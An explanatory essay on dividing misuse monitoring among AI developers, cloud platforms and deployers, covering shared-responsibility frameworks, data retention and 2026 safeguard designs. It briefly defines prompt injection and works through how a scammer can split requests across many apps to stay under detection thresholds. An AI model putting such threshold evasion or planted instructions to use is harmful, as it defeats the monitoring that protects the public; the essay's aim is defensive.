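# Dividing misuse monitoring between AI model developers and deployers

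## Developers, deployers and the steps of misuse monitoring

Misuse monitoring means detecting when someone uses an AI model to cause harm or in breach of its developer's rules, and responding. When one company both trains the model and runs the product, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, that company is clearly responsible for monitoring. But many businesses that offer AI products did not train the model inside them. A bank with a chatbot or a start-up with a tutoring app typically rents a model from a developer such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google and sends it text through an API, an interface that lets one program call another. Each request then passes through at least two companies, and often three or four. Any of them could monitor for misuse, and how they should divide the work is unsettled.

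The model developer trains the model and sets the conditions for its use. The deployer builds a product or an internal tool on a model it did not train. A cloud platform, such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google, may operate between them, serving the developer's model from its own data centres. The end user is the person or program that uses the deployer's product. Other writers use different names, some of them misleading. For example, the *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026) from CoSAI, an industry coalition, calls the deployer an "application developer".

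ShanShan Pa, writing for ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security managers, compares the developer to a car manufacturer, the deployer to a dealer or rental firm, and the end user to the driver. The driver is responsible for speeding, but Pa also expects the deployer to monitor use and keep audit logs to prevent its customers from misusing the model. Developers and deployers, however, have reasons to prefer a narrower role. According to Norhashim, in *Responsibility for AI*, the record of an AI Singapore roundtable for industry, government and academia, developers want to sell their models without much liability for what deployers do, and deployers do not want to be liable for factors outside their control.

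### One request, from end user to model and back

When a student types a question into the tutoring app, the deployer's server receives it first. The deployer may know the student's email address, payment card and earlier conversations. Its server adds instructions, such as to teach rather than just give the answer, and sends them with the question to the company running the model. Every student's requests arrive under the deployer's API key, a secret string that identifies the deployer as the customer. Unless the deployer marks which student sent each request, they all appear to come from one large customer.

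The usual way to mark a request is to attach a user identifier. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends that deployers hash each user's username or email address and send the resulting code with each request. The code stays the same for the same person without revealing who they are. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic requires deployers to send an identifier.

Some deployers send their traffic through a gateway, a service that reaches many developers' models over one connection and can switch to another when one fails. The identifier is lost unless the gateway forwards it. Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* describes a gateway that translates the identifier into the field each provider expects and forwards it to whichever provider serves the request, including when an OpenAI or Anthropic model runs on another company's cloud. For embeddings, the lists of numbers that search tools use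 to represent text, however, only OpenAI's models receive the identifier.

The request then reaches a cloud platform or the developer's own servers, and the difference matters a good deal. On Azure, Microsoft hosts the models itself, checks prompts and responses for harmful content in real time, and does not make them available to OpenAI. The arrangement at Amazon's cloud division is similar. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* states that AWS does not share the text it retains for abuse detection with the outside companies whose models it serves. So the company that trained the model may never see the request. A deployer that buys directly from OpenAI is in another position: OpenAI by default keeps abuse monitoring logs for up to 30 days, and these may hold prompts, responses and the verdicts of its automated classifiers. (Approved customers can have their content left out, under an arrangement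 called zero data retention.)

The answer returns by the same route, and the deployer can check it once more before the student reads it. None of these companies can see from the exchange alone what the student does with the answer afterwards.

### Three kinds of misuser

The simplest case is a bad end user of an honest deployer, such as a student who uses the tutoring app to write malware, because the deployer can deal with this person directly. OpenAI advises deployers to make users register and log in, and notes that asking for a credit card or ID reduces the risk further. Anthropic advises them to warn, throttle or suspend users who repeatedly break its rules. If the developer's classifiers flag a user identifier, the deployer can look up whose it is and close that account. Without the identifier, the developer can act only against the deployer as a whole, and every other student loses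 access to the app.

Sometimes the deployer is the one committing the crime. Anthropic (2025) included a romance scam bot among the case studies in its August threat report. TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic warns its AI tool Claude is being used for extortion* describes it as a Telegram bot, one of a number of fraud products for sale online, that used a model's command of languages to manipulate victims emotionally and extort money from them. Nobody can expect the seller of such a bot to police its buyers. A dishonest deployer can invent user identifiers, ignore complaints and respond to a developer's warning by opening a new account. The developer or the cloud platform has to detect and respond to the misuse, because no one else in the supply chain wants it to stop.

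The third misuser is a thief with an honest deployer's credentials. AWS's *Resource Hijacking* describes how someone who has taken over a customer's AWS identity, with the right permissions, can send prompts to the models on Bedrock and resell the access, while the customer gets the bill. These requests can bypass the deployer's app, in which case its logins and content filters catch nothing. The evidence is as much in the account's behaviour as in the text of the prompts. AWS's GuardDuty tool can detect a user who signs in from a new location and removes the safety filters on a model. The deployer can also help, because it knows which calls it did not make and can revoke the stolen key.

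No single rule works for all of these cases. Telling the deployer first makes sense when the misuser is a student or a thief, but it is self-defeating when the misuser is the deployer. A developer that sees a flagged stream of requests may not know which kind of misuser is behind it.

### Six steps, and who answers for them

Monitoring sounds like one activity. It is a chain of at least six, and different companies can hold different links.

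1. Record. Some company keeps the prompts, the responses, and the account and time they belong to. David S, in *To SOC or not to SOC?*, a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warns that logging can stop without anyone noticing; one remedy is to send a test signal through the system and raise an alarm if it fails to appear in the logs.
2. Detect. Software searches the traffic for signs of misuse and raises a flag. Microsoft looks for recurring content or behaviour that suggests a breach of its terms.
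3. Review. A person or another model decides whether the flag is right. Microsoft takes a sample of the customer's prompts and responses and has AI models review them by default, with human reviewers as necessary. Those reviewers can open only text that the system has flagged or that belongs to a potentially abusive pattern.
4. Respond. The company blocks a request, slows an account down, suspends it or closes it.
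5. Notify. The company that found the misuse tells the other parties. Microsoft emails the customer, who typically gets a chance to explain or to fix the problem before losing access, unless the abuse is severe or recurring.
6. Report to authorities. AWS, for instance, may report apparent child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such reports. Reporting can also be less formal: in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), an account of operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, Anthropic describes sharing intelligence with authorities and industry partners where appropriate.

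The order of the steps can vary. A real-time filter responds before any review, and Microsoft's email usually goes out before a suspension. But a failure at one step undermines the steps after it. AWS sends its questions about suspected violations to the email address on the customer's account, and may suspend a customer who does not reply. If that address belongs to an engineer who left last year, nobody at the customer receives the questions, even though AWS has detected the problem.

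For each step, the responsible party does the work and the accountable party answers for the result. If the owner of a block of flats hires a mechanic to inspect the lift, the mechanic is responsible for the inspection, but the owner is accountable to the tenants if the lift fails. One party may be both, and several parties may share the work, but CoSAI holds that each activity should have exactly one accountable party. Companies do not always distinguish the two terms. AWS tells Bedrock's customers that they are "responsible" for what their end users put into a model and for the content that comes out, while AWS itself may run the abuse detection. Under the definitions above, AWS is responsible for some of the work and the customer is accountable for the use.

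### A precedent in outsourced security

Companies have divided similar work before, when defending their own computer systems. A security operations centre is a team that watches an organisation's systems for attacks. According to NCSC's *Building a Security Operations Centre (SOC)*, its purpose is to limit the damage from attacks that get past preventive defences. Software collects logs from servers, firewalls and applications, compares them against rules and produces alerts. Analysts then sort the alerts and investigate those that look real. *Challenges towards Building an effective Cyber Security Operations Centre* (Onwubiko and Ouazzane, 2022) compares a monitoring platform to an unfurnished house, because it has nothing to monitor until someone connects the organisation's systems to it, one by one.

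Many organisations pay an outside firm, known as a managed security provider, to do some of this. The definition in the European Union's NIS2 directive on cybersecurity, which appears in *Complying with Cybersecurity Legislation* (2026), covers any managed service provider that carries out or assists with activities related to managing cybersecurity risk. Onwubiko and Ouazzane give two main reasons for hiring one: clients believe the provider has the expertise, and the provider's staff work around the clock while the client's staff work only office hours. They observe that most companies now use a hybrid arrangement, in which the provider does the continuous monitoring and the client remains accountable for managing incidents.

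Model developers and deployers resemble outside security analysts and internal teams in what each side knows. David S points out that outside analysts can lack knowledge of a client's systems and may respond less promptly than an internal team, but that a central team can spot an attacker who is probing many services at once. A model developer likewise sees traffic from many deployers and can notice the same scam running through a dozen accounts, but it does not know that one deployer's users are security researchers who ask about malware for their work. The deployer does know this, but it knows nothing about other deployers' users.

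The resemblance is limited because a client hires a managed security provider for its own protection, whereas a deployer pays for a model and gets monitoring that is partly meant to protect the public from the deployer and enforce the developer's own rules. The developer therefore has to consider from the start that its customer may be misusing the model, which a security contractor does not do with its client.

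### Three forms of access

How much monitoring is possible depends on how the deployer gets the model. With a plain API, the deployer uses the model unmodified, and every request runs through the servers of the developer or a cloud platform. The company that runs those servers can carry out all six steps, within any limits it has agreed to on storing text.

A fine-tuned model is one that the deployer has trained further on its own examples. If the developer or platform still hosts the model, that company continues to handle the requests. Microsoft applies its real-time checks to both base and fine-tuned models, and also tests fine-tuned models for harmful responses. However, monitoring may involve fewer steps. For the customised models covered by AWS's *Deployment of Amazon Nova Forge Models in Amazon SageMaker Inference abuse detection*, automated classifiers look for harmful content, but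 no AWS employee reads the inputs or outputs.

Anyone who downloads a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, can run it on their own machines. No requests go back to the developer, so it has nothing to record. According to *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026), the developer is left with model cards that describe the model, acceptable use policies, and licences. Permissive licences leave little legal room even for restrictions on use. None of these documents can detect misuse. The duty to monitor can therefore fall only on whoever runs the model, who may be a careful hospital, a hosting company with thousands of customers of its own, or the person misusing it.

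Developers' own statements do not settle who should hold the duty for each of the six steps and each form of access. Anthropic's *I’m planning to launch a product using the Claude API* calls safety "a shared responsibility" and committed partners "a second line of defense", but does not say where the first line ends. Participants in Norhashim's roundtable asked whether developers should have a continuing obligation to monitor how others use their systems, and did not resolve the question. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) offers a more definite principle, that deployers should take on the tasks for which they have enough information or capability to act usefully, or substantially more of it than others in the chain. This is a sensible starting point, but it is hard to apply when the relevant information is split between parties.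 For example, the deployer may know who the student is while only the cloud platform has kept what the student wrote.

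## Shared responsibility, from cloud computing to AI

Cloud providers faced a similar question before AI companies did. A business that rents servers from Amazon or Microsoft may leave a database open to the internet, or the provider may leave a flaw in the underlying machines. Providers responded by publishing the shared responsibility model, which divides security duties between a provider and its customer. Microsoft and CoSAI have since adapted it to AI, so it is the obvious starting point for dividing misuse monitoring.

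### The cloud model

Under AWS's *Shared Responsibility Model*, AWS is responsible for security "of" the cloud, meaning the buildings, the hardware and the software that runs its services. The customer is responsible for security "in" the cloud, meaning whatever it puts there. The exact division depends on the service. A customer that rents a virtual server has to patch the operating system and configure the firewall. With S3, a file storage service, AWS runs the operating system, so the customer has nothing to patch but still has to decide how to encrypt its files and who may open them.

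Cloud services fall into three standard types. NSA's *Uphold the Cloud Shared Responsibility Model* (2024), a guide from the US National Security Agency, gives roughly this division for them:

| Type of service | The provider secures | The customer secures |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure, such as a virtual server | Physical equipment and the separation between customers | Operating system, applications, network rules, data, accounts |
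| Platform, such as a managed database | Hardware, operating system, networking and platform software | Its own code, its settings, network access between applications, data, accounts |
| Software, such as hosted email | All of this and the application itself | Settings, data, accounts |

The customer's share shrinks from top to bottom but never disappears. Microsoft's *Shared responsibility in the cloud* says that customers always look after data, accounts, access management, and endpoints such as laptops and phones. A deployer that rents a model through an API normally uses a platform service, the category in which CoSAI places Amazon's Bedrock and Microsoft's Azure AI.

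Some duties, which AWS calls shared controls, fall to both the provider and the customer, but each carries out its part separately. For example, AWS patches its infrastructure and the customer patches its own operating system and applications, and each can do so without knowing much about the other's work.

Detection is harder to divide in this way. According to the NSA, providers are not responsible for detecting when someone exploits a customer's resources if the customer's own mistake allowed it. But nobody knows the cause of an attack when the first odd login appears, so this rule is more useful for assigning blame afterwards than for deciding who should be watching.

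### How well customers understand the line

The NSA warns that customers often assume the provider protects more than it does, and so fail to act. A survey by the security firm Barracuda Networks supports this (reported in AWSInsider, 2017). It found that 64% of IT leaders thought their infrastructure provider was responsible for securing customer data, and 60% thought the same of operating systems. Both are the customer's responsibility, yet 61% of respondents in Europe, the Middle East and Africa claimed to understand their obligations fully.

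People can know the term without understanding the model. In Oracle and KPMG's *Demystifying the Cloud Shared Responsibility Security Model* (2020), 96% of respondents said they were very or pretty familiar with the term, but only 8% said they fully understood the model for every type of cloud service, down from 18% a year earlier. Among chief information security officers, the figure was 7%. Respondents found software services the most confusing, even though customers have the least to do there. IT Brew's *More than half of IT professionals aren’t familiar with the shared responsibility* (2024) reports on a later and much smaller survey, in which only 49% of 131 professionals knew the term.

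Customers may also understand how responsibility is divided and want it divided differently. TechTarget's *Security highlights from AWS re:Invent 2025* (2025) reports that 92% believe cloud providers should help secure their workloads, although the shared responsibility model does not require it.

Some caution is warranted with these numbers, because Oracle sells cloud services, KPMG sells advice, and the security companies OPSWAT and F5 were behind the 2024 survey. "Fully understand" is also a strong claim for anyone to make. Government auditors provide better evidence, because they check what organisations did. *Selected Agencies Need to Better Protect Cloud Data* (2026), a report by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, examined eight cloud systems at four federal agencies. The agencies fully performed continuous monitoring for three of the eight. Most had a monitoring plan, but they did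 not always review the monitoring material their providers delivered.

GAO's earlier review, from 2023, found that agencies had defined security responsibilities for almost all the systems it examined and had plans for continuous monitoring, but did not always carry them out, SecurityWeek reported. Confusion about who was responsible was therefore only part of the problem. An AI deployer may also know that it should review flags and still fail to do so.

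### CoSAI's layers, roles and rows

CoSAI published its framework in May 2026. The reviewers included employees of Google, Amazon and Anthropic, companies that would hold duties under it. The framework divides an AI system into five layers:

1. AI Business and Usage covers the purposes, policies and industry regulations that govern the system's use.
2. AI Information covers the data that the system draws on and who has access to it.
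3. AI Application is the product or tool built on the model.
4. AI Platform is the service that runs the model and may offer fine-tuning.
5. AI Model Provider covers the training of the model, its testing and its documentation.

Eight roles go with these layers. CoSAI's "model provider" is the model developer, its "application developer" is the deployer, and its "AI platform provider" is often a cloud platform. Whoever operates the model that runs on the platform has a separate role. The other four roles are the data provider, the supplier of software for AI agents, the user, and governance, which covers the people who set an organisation's rules for AI and check that others follow them. One company can hold several roles.

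CoSAI then takes activities one by one and marks each party as accountable, responsible, supporting or not involved. Five of its rows bear on misuse. (The table below leaves out the suppliers of agent software, which CoSAI gives a supporting role in four of these rows and does not list in the fifth.)

| Activity | Model developer | Cloud platform | Deployer | End user or organisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
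| Content filtering and moderation | Accountable | Support | Support | Responsible |
| Application safety systems | Support | Support | Accountable | Responsible |
| Model safety and security systems | Accountable | Support | Support | Not involved |
| Fine-tuning and customisation | Accountable | Support | Responsible | Support |
| Usage monitoring and enforcement | Support | Support | Not involved | Accountable |

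The last row comes from CoSAI's table about an organisation whose own staff use services such as ChatGPT or Claude outside its formal applications. Making the employer accountable is reasonable in that situation, but the row does not address who should monitor misuse when a tutoring company's students are members of the public.

The final column is also a problem in other rows, because it combines the end user and the organisation. A hospital that buys a chatbot for its staff can sensibly be responsible for operating a content filter. But if the end user is a stranger trying to write malware, the same row makes that person responsible for filtering their own misuse. CoSAI seems to have had a corporate customer in mind.

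The content filtering row is also a problem because it makes the model developer accountable even when another company runs the filter and keeps the results. Microsoft does not share customers' logs and content with model providers, so a developer whose model runs on Azure could test the model before release but could not check from the traffic whether the filter was catching misuse.

CoSAI's stated scope is the security of AI systems. It excludes content safety, including the generation of malware and phishing messages, so the project does not cover the student who writes malware with a tutoring app or the seller of a romance scam bot. Using its framework as a plan for misuse monitoring would go beyond the scope its writers set.

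### Microsoft's model, and Amazon's lack of one

Microsoft's shared responsibility model for AI is simpler, with three layers: the platform that runs the AI model, the application built on it, and the way people use that application. Whoever performs the tasks in a layer is generally responsible for their security. Microsoft runs both the platform and the application for Copilot, its finished assistant. With Azure's model services, the customer builds the application. An organisation that brings its own model and rents only infrastructure takes on most of the work. Microsoft advises customers to begin with finished products, which leave them with the least to do.

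According to Microsoft's *Artificial Intelligence overview*, Microsoft operates model safety systems, including abuse detection, for its platform and software services, while customers on the platform are accountable for the safety systems in their own applications. These customers "must take proactive steps to mitigate misuse", but the overview does not specify what they must look for or what they must do with a warning from Microsoft.

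Microsoft and CoSAI also disagree in places where a deployer would need one answer. For example, CoSAI makes the model developer accountable for fine-tuning. Microsoft describes the tuning of models on its platform as shared with the customer, but later lists fine-tuning among the things the customer owns. They also differ on prompt injection, an attack in which someone plants instructions in text that the model will read. Microsoft makes customers accountable for mitigating the risk within their environment, while CoSAI divides accountability between the model developer, the cloud platform, the deployer and the organisation that uses the product.

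Microsoft has since added a separate shared responsibility model for AI agents. According to SecurityBrief Asia, it has also revised its internal Responsible AI Standard to reflect its different roles in models, platform services and applications.

CoSAI noted in May 2026 that AWS had published no shared responsibility model for AI. That still appears to be the case, as AWS's page on its general model had no section on AI in July 2026. The nearest equivalent is security guidance from AWS (2026), which refers customers to two "scoping matrices". One defines the scope of security for different uses of generative AI, and the other defines how much autonomy an agent has. An AWS event for start-ups does divide the security of agents along a "shared responsibility line", but a deployer on Bedrock has to piece together its duties from the documents and terms of individual services.

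### The argument for dividing duties by layer

Behind all these schemes is an argument that runs roughly as follows:

1. Controls separate by layer, so that each can work without the others.
2. Each layer has one controller.
3. Therefore each duty has one owner, the party that controls its layer.

Both premises have held up well enough in cloud computing. SoftwareOne (2026), a software reseller, attributes the success of the cloud model to separable layers with handoff points clear enough to write into a contract. It adds that the process took years and that AI agents break the scheme. In the patching example, separation lets the company that runs a server fix it without asking the customer, because whether the server is patched doesn't depend on the customer's business.

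Misuse is different because identifying it often requires knowing the context of a request. A bank's fraud team and a thief might both ask a model to "Write an urgent email asking the customer to confirm a payment." The platform receives the same words from each. Telling them apart requires knowing who is asking and where the email will go, and those facts belong to the application and usage layers. Microsoft's description reflects this overlap by having one safety system inspect prompts and responses at the platform and another inspect content within the application.

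The objection is stronger for some kinds of misuse than others. A request for sexual material involving children is misuse in any product, so the company running the model can block it without knowing anything about the deployer. The text alone is much weaker evidence of misuse when a request involves fraud, or malware that might be part of legitimate security research.

Cloud providers and their customers also never had to divide the work of reading content. NSA observes that many cloud providers commit to accessing a customer's resources only in specific circumstances, and often only with the customer's consent or notification. A company that monitors an AI model for misuse, however, has to examine customers' content routinely. The cloud precedent is useful for dividing the upkeep of machines but offers little guidance on who should review content.

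The second premise, that each layer has one controller, visibly failed in June 2026. Until then, AWS had kept Bedrock prompts from the companies whose models it serves. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it required customers who wanted those models to agree that their prompts and outputs would be shared with Anthropic, retained for 30 days, and possibly reviewed by humans. Securosis' *AWS destroyed the value proposition for Bedrock*, a critique from a security research firm, notes that Anthropic presented this as a way to catch novel attacks and jailbreaks, and that it said it would ask the same for future models of similar capability.

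Three parties now had some control over one layer. AWS ran the service, Anthropic could review the traffic, and the customer had to change a setting to permit this. The two companies described the arrangement differently. AWS told customers that their data would leave its security boundary, while Anthropic said on its support page that retained data from Bedrock stayed in the customer's AWS environment. Securosis suggests that these could both be true if Anthropic's classifiers and reviewers read the data where it is stored. It mainly objects that AWS gave security teams no warning and that anyone with a suitable key could change the setting for a whole account. The change did, however, let Anthropic see misuse that it could not see before.

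CoSAI has a reasonable reply to the charge that misuse crosses layers. An event can cross layers even if the controls against it do not. Its example is a prompt injection attack that gets past the safeguards of a customer service chatbot and exposes personal information from a connected database. CoSAI divides accountability as follows:

- The model developer is accountable for how easily the underlying model falls for such attacks, and for documenting known weaknesses.
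- The cloud platform is accountable for keeping customers' processes apart, which limits the damage.
- The deployer is accountable for checking inputs and for controls that should have kept the chatbot away from the data.
- The organisation using the chatbot is accountable for classifying the data, deciding what the chatbot may reach, and maintaining procedures for incidents.

Without such a division, CoSAI expects the developer to blame the configuration, the platform to blame its customer, and the application team to blame the model's limitations. Dividing responsibility lets investigators ask which layers' controls failed and who must repair each one, without having to attribute the attack to a single cause.

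The defence works better for prevention than for monitoring. Most of the duties in the example apply before an attack, and none of the four companies is named as the one that should notice the attack while it is happening. Elsewhere in the framework, CoSAI suggests that organisations put a nearly identical incident to an AI system and ask it, "Who owns detection, containment, eradication, and lessons learned?", but CoSAI doesn't provide a worked answer.

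### Testing the one-accountable-party principle

CoSAI does not consistently follow its own principle of one accountable party per activity. Its main matrix has a customer line and a provider line for each layer, across four types of service. The provider line reads "provider-managed" in all 20 cells, and the customer line reads "customer-owned" in seven of the corresponding cells. These labels contradict each other, because CoSAI defines a provider-managed layer as one that the provider owns and operates, and a customer-owned layer as one for which the customer has full accountability and the provider offers no default controls.

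A charitable reader could take each line to describe only that party's portion, and the detailed tables in the appendix support this reading. On rented infrastructure, for instance, they make the customer responsible for the guardrails and monitoring in the platform layer, and the provider responsible for the computing, storage and networking. But then the layer no longer identifies the accountable party, and a company has to check individual components to find out what it must do.

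Other parts of the framework explicitly make more than one party accountable. A table of evidence requirements names two accountable parties for three of the five layers. For highly autonomous agents, the supplier of the agent software has "shared accountability" with the deployer. For documents that a model retrieves to help it answer, accountability on a platform service is described only as "shared". These exceptions suggest that CoSAI found the principle hard to apply where two parties influence the same behaviour, though they do not refute it.

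The same problem is worse for detection. Suppose a student uses three accounts on the tutoring app to assemble a phishing kit, asking for one piece at a time. Neither the cloud platform nor the deployer can detect the scheme alone. The platform has kept the text and might recognise the pieces, but it sees three unrelated user identifiers. The deployer knows that the same payment card is behind all three accounts but has deleted the conversations.

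One party could still be accountable for detection. A deployer could be accountable while relying on the platform's flags, just as a building owner is accountable for a lift that someone else inspects. Or the platform could be accountable while relying on the deployer to link accounts. Either choice works only if the accountable party can get what it needs from the other. A building owner can dismiss a mechanic who sends no report, but a small tutoring company has no such leverage over Microsoft. CoSAI's "support" would therefore have to become a definite obligation that specifies which records the other party must hand over and how quickly.

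The two companies might instead divide the activity until each part had one owner, with the platform accountable for scanning text and the deployer for supplying identifiers. This would formally satisfy the principle, but both companies could do their parts without anyone connecting the three accounts. To be useful for monitoring, the principle has to apply to the joint result, detecting the student, as well as to the tasks that contribute to it. The framework sets no penalty for failure and leaves enforcement to law, contracts and an organisation's own policies.

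The hardest case for CoSAI is misuse that one person spreads across many deployers. A scammer might send a few requests through each of a dozen apps, so no deployer sees anything alarming. None of the rows clearly covers this. Content filtering and model safety come closest, and both make the model developer accountable, but a filter can classify every exchange correctly and still miss a pattern across customers. CoSAI recognises the reverse case, in which one application depends on many suppliers and no one oversees the whole. But its method starts from a single organisation's system and breaks it into components, so a pattern that exists only across systems does not fall under any component.

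The natural candidate for a new row is the company that runs the model for all of those deployers, since only it receives all the requests. That company is OpenAI for apps that buy directly from OpenAI, and Microsoft for apps on Azure. If the scammer's dozen apps are spread over both, neither company has the complete pattern, and making either accountable would require the two competitors to share information, which CoSAI's framework does not provide for.

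## Who can see misuse and who keeps the records

A scammer who works through a dozen apps goes unnoticed because no company sees enough of the scheme. What a company can see, its visibility, has three parts. Content is the text of prompts and responses. Identity and context cover who the end user is and what the work is for. Patterns across customers appear only when someone compares the traffic of many deployers. Each party normally has the following:

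| Party | Content | Identity and context | Patterns across customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer | Yes, for its own product | Yes | No |
| Cloud platform that runs the model | Yes, at least while it processes a request | Only the deployer's account and any user identifier | Yes, among its own customers |
| Developer that sells directly | Yes, at least while it processes a request | Only the deployer's account and any user identifier | Yes, among its direct customers |
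| Developer whose model a cloud platform runs | Usually not | No | No |

A deployer can check what a suspicious user asked last week only if it has kept a copy, such as a chat history. Anthropic advises deployers on Amazon's Bedrock service to turn on a private storage bucket so that they can evaluate prompts and responses themselves.

It can also be hard to tell which company is monitoring a deployer, because two deployers can rent the same model through the same cloud company and be monitored by different companies. Amazon's cloud, AWS, sells Anthropic's model, Claude, in two ways. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, AWS processes the data when a deployer uses Bedrock, but Anthropic processes it when the deployer uses Claude Platform on AWS. Google likewise has one version that it manages and another that Anthropic manages. On Microsoft's cloud, Anthropic processes the data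 for Claude, but Microsoft doesn't share traffic to OpenAI's models with OpenAI.

### Three hundred requests through thirty apps

Suppose every deployer raises an alarm when one user makes 50 suspicious requests in a month. A scammer who wants help with 300 fake invoices and letters sends ten suspicious requests through each of 30 apps, so no deployer raises an alarm. A company that received all 300 requests and knew they came from one person would count six times the threshold. If the scammer used the apps one after another, that company would raise the alarm at the fiftieth request, before the scammer had used the other 25 apps.

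The deployers could lower their threshold to ten suspicious requests a month. But honest people make suspicious requests too, such as a novelist writing about fraud or a bank employee preparing staff training. If 40 honest users of each app reach ten in a month, the 30 deployers would have to review 1,200 innocent people to find one scammer. The scammer could then stay below the new threshold by sending at most nine requests through each of 34 apps.

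Even if a large platform receives all 300 requests, they do not stand out in its traffic, so it first has to group them. User identifiers may not help, because the scammer can register with 30 email addresses, and deployers that hash the same address by different methods get different codes. The platform also doesn't see the scammer's IP address, because the requests arrive from the deployers' servers. It has to rely mainly on the text, such as the same bank's name or odd phrase repeated across requests. This helps explain why developers who want to find such patterns ask to store content and not just to count alarms.

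Splitting the apps between two clouds would not hide this scheme. With 15 apps on Bedrock and 15 on Azure, each platform would count 150 requests. But a smaller campaign of 80 requests, divided evenly, could escape detection because each platform would count only 40.

### The licensed security tester

Pooled records can also mislead. Suppose a security firm deploys a model for its staff, including a tester who has a licence and a client's written permission to attack the client's network. The tester asks the model for help with 60 exploits in a week. The platform can see that this user has passed the threshold of 50, but it can't see the permission, which the deployer has on file. If four colleagues do similar work, the activity looks even more suspicious to the platform, because five accounts writing related attack code resemble an organised group.

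The deployer could prevent the mistake by passing on what it knows. Anthropic's API has a feature called user profiles that lets a deployer send metadata about its end customers without any prompts or responses. Anthropic keeps a profile until the deployer deletes it, so zero data retention does not cover the feature. Anthropic would still have to decide whether to believe the information, since a dishonest deployer could describe every user as a licensed tester.

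### Zero data retention and its exceptions

Many deployers do not want the company that runs the model to keep any text. Under zero data retention, the provider does not store prompts and responses after processing a request, though classifiers still check each exchange as it passes. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that the established safety systems for these customers evaluate interactions individually. These systems can catch a blatant request but may miss a subtle one, because they have no earlier exchanges to compare it with.

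The promise also has exceptions. Under these agreements, Anthropic still keeps the results of its safety classifiers to enforce its usage policy. If its automated systems flag a session, it may keep the text for up to two years. OpenAI keeps images that may show child sexual abuse, which it has a legal duty to report.

Other exceptions exist because some features cannot work without storage. OpenAI, for example, stores data from fine-tuning jobs until the customer deletes it. Anthropic warns customers not to rely on its API to block ineligible features, so a programmer at a bank could use a feature that the bank's agreement doesn't cover. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* sensibly recommends that buyers ask what "zero retention" covers, including metadata, telemetry and safety signals.

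A deployer that chooses zero data retention also takes on more of the monitoring, even if it employs no one who can do it. OpenAI makes customers who choose this option responsible for ensuring that their users follow OpenAI's policies. The same condition applies to Modified Abuse Monitoring, a milder option that keeps customers' text out of the abuse logs but lets other features continue to store data.

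Microsoft offers an option on Azure called modified abuse monitoring. Customers with highly sensitive data can apply to turn off both the storage of text for abuse monitoring and the human review of flagged text. Once these are off, Microsoft's real-time filter still checks each exchange, but Microsoft has no stored text to search for patterns.

### The argument for developer logs

In 2026 Anthropic began to argue that checking one exchange at a time was no longer enough for its strongest models. According to its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, the most sophisticated misuse can involve many tasks spread over multiple sessions and accounts. Detecting this misuse therefore requires storing data long enough to correlate those tasks.

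Concluding from this that the developer must keep the logs requires one more premise. The full argument is that serious misuse spans sessions and accounts, that only stored and pooled records reveal it, and that only the developer can pool them. Events in the second half of 2026 tested each of these claims.

### From June to December 2026

Before June, a company using Claude on Bedrock could expect nobody to keep its text. AWS's *Data retention* confirms that this is still true for an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, whichever setting the customer chooses. According to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic*, Bedrock got through corporate procurement, legal review and security questionnaires because it guaranteed that model developers would not see customers' text.

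Anthropic's 30-day retention rule for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 took effect on 9 June. The rule covered every platform that offered the models, according to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. On Bedrock, customers gave Anthropic access to their text by selecting provider_data_share, the only setting these models accepted. Anthropic called the rule "unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention" in a risk report quoted in Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative*.

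Customers' security teams could easily miss someone turning sharing on. AWS logged the change under a different source from ordinary Bedrock activity, and InfoQ warned that tools monitoring only the usual source would not detect it. On 12 June AWS announced that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access to both models, citing a US export control directive. Anyone who had enabled sharing in the three days since the launch still had to turn it off. Fable 5 later returned to Bedrock.

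OpenAI offered an alternative on 19 August, when it previewed Private Safety Processing. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) presented OpenAI and Anthropic as rivals on this point. In the version for zero data retention, prompts and responses are kept in storage that the customer controls. Automated systems look for patterns across related interactions. If they find one, the customer gets a full alert, while OpenAI receives only the alert's category and severity, which it can use to decide whether to act against the account. OpenAI staff cannot read the text even after a flag, but the customer may send them some of it to appeal a decision or support an investigation.

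OpenAI promised a technical white paper for September. The paper has appeared, and OpenAI now refers API customers to one of its appendices. The same documentation explains when OpenAI can stop offering zero data retention. After written notice, it can make a model ineligible for a particular customer in one of two ways:

- Under Private Retention, OpenAI stores encrypted text on its own infrastructure, and people do not review it unless the law requires them to.
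- Under Safety Retention, which is for investigating or preventing severe risks, OpenAI may keep text that its classifiers flag and have people read it.

Anthropic changed its approach in September with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it designed with more than 100 customers, including the largest US banks. Text stays in the customer's own cloud account, under the customer's encryption keys. Automated systems analyse a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities, and send flags to the customer, whose staff review them. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* names Munish Kumar Sharma, head of information security at Wells Fargo, among those who endorsed the design. Sharma says in Anthropic's announcement, "We keep custody of our data while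 Anthropic operates the detection."

*Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) reported on 24 November that the system had entered public beta. When the system detects a threat, it now creates a "Safety Case", a record that contains no prompts or responses. Security teams can retrieve it from their own storage or feed it into the software where they handle other alerts. According to *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026), the cloud provider runs the safeguards on Bedrock and on the version of Claude that Google manages, and the data stays in that provider's environment. Employees of Anthropic and the cloud providers cannot read the conversations.

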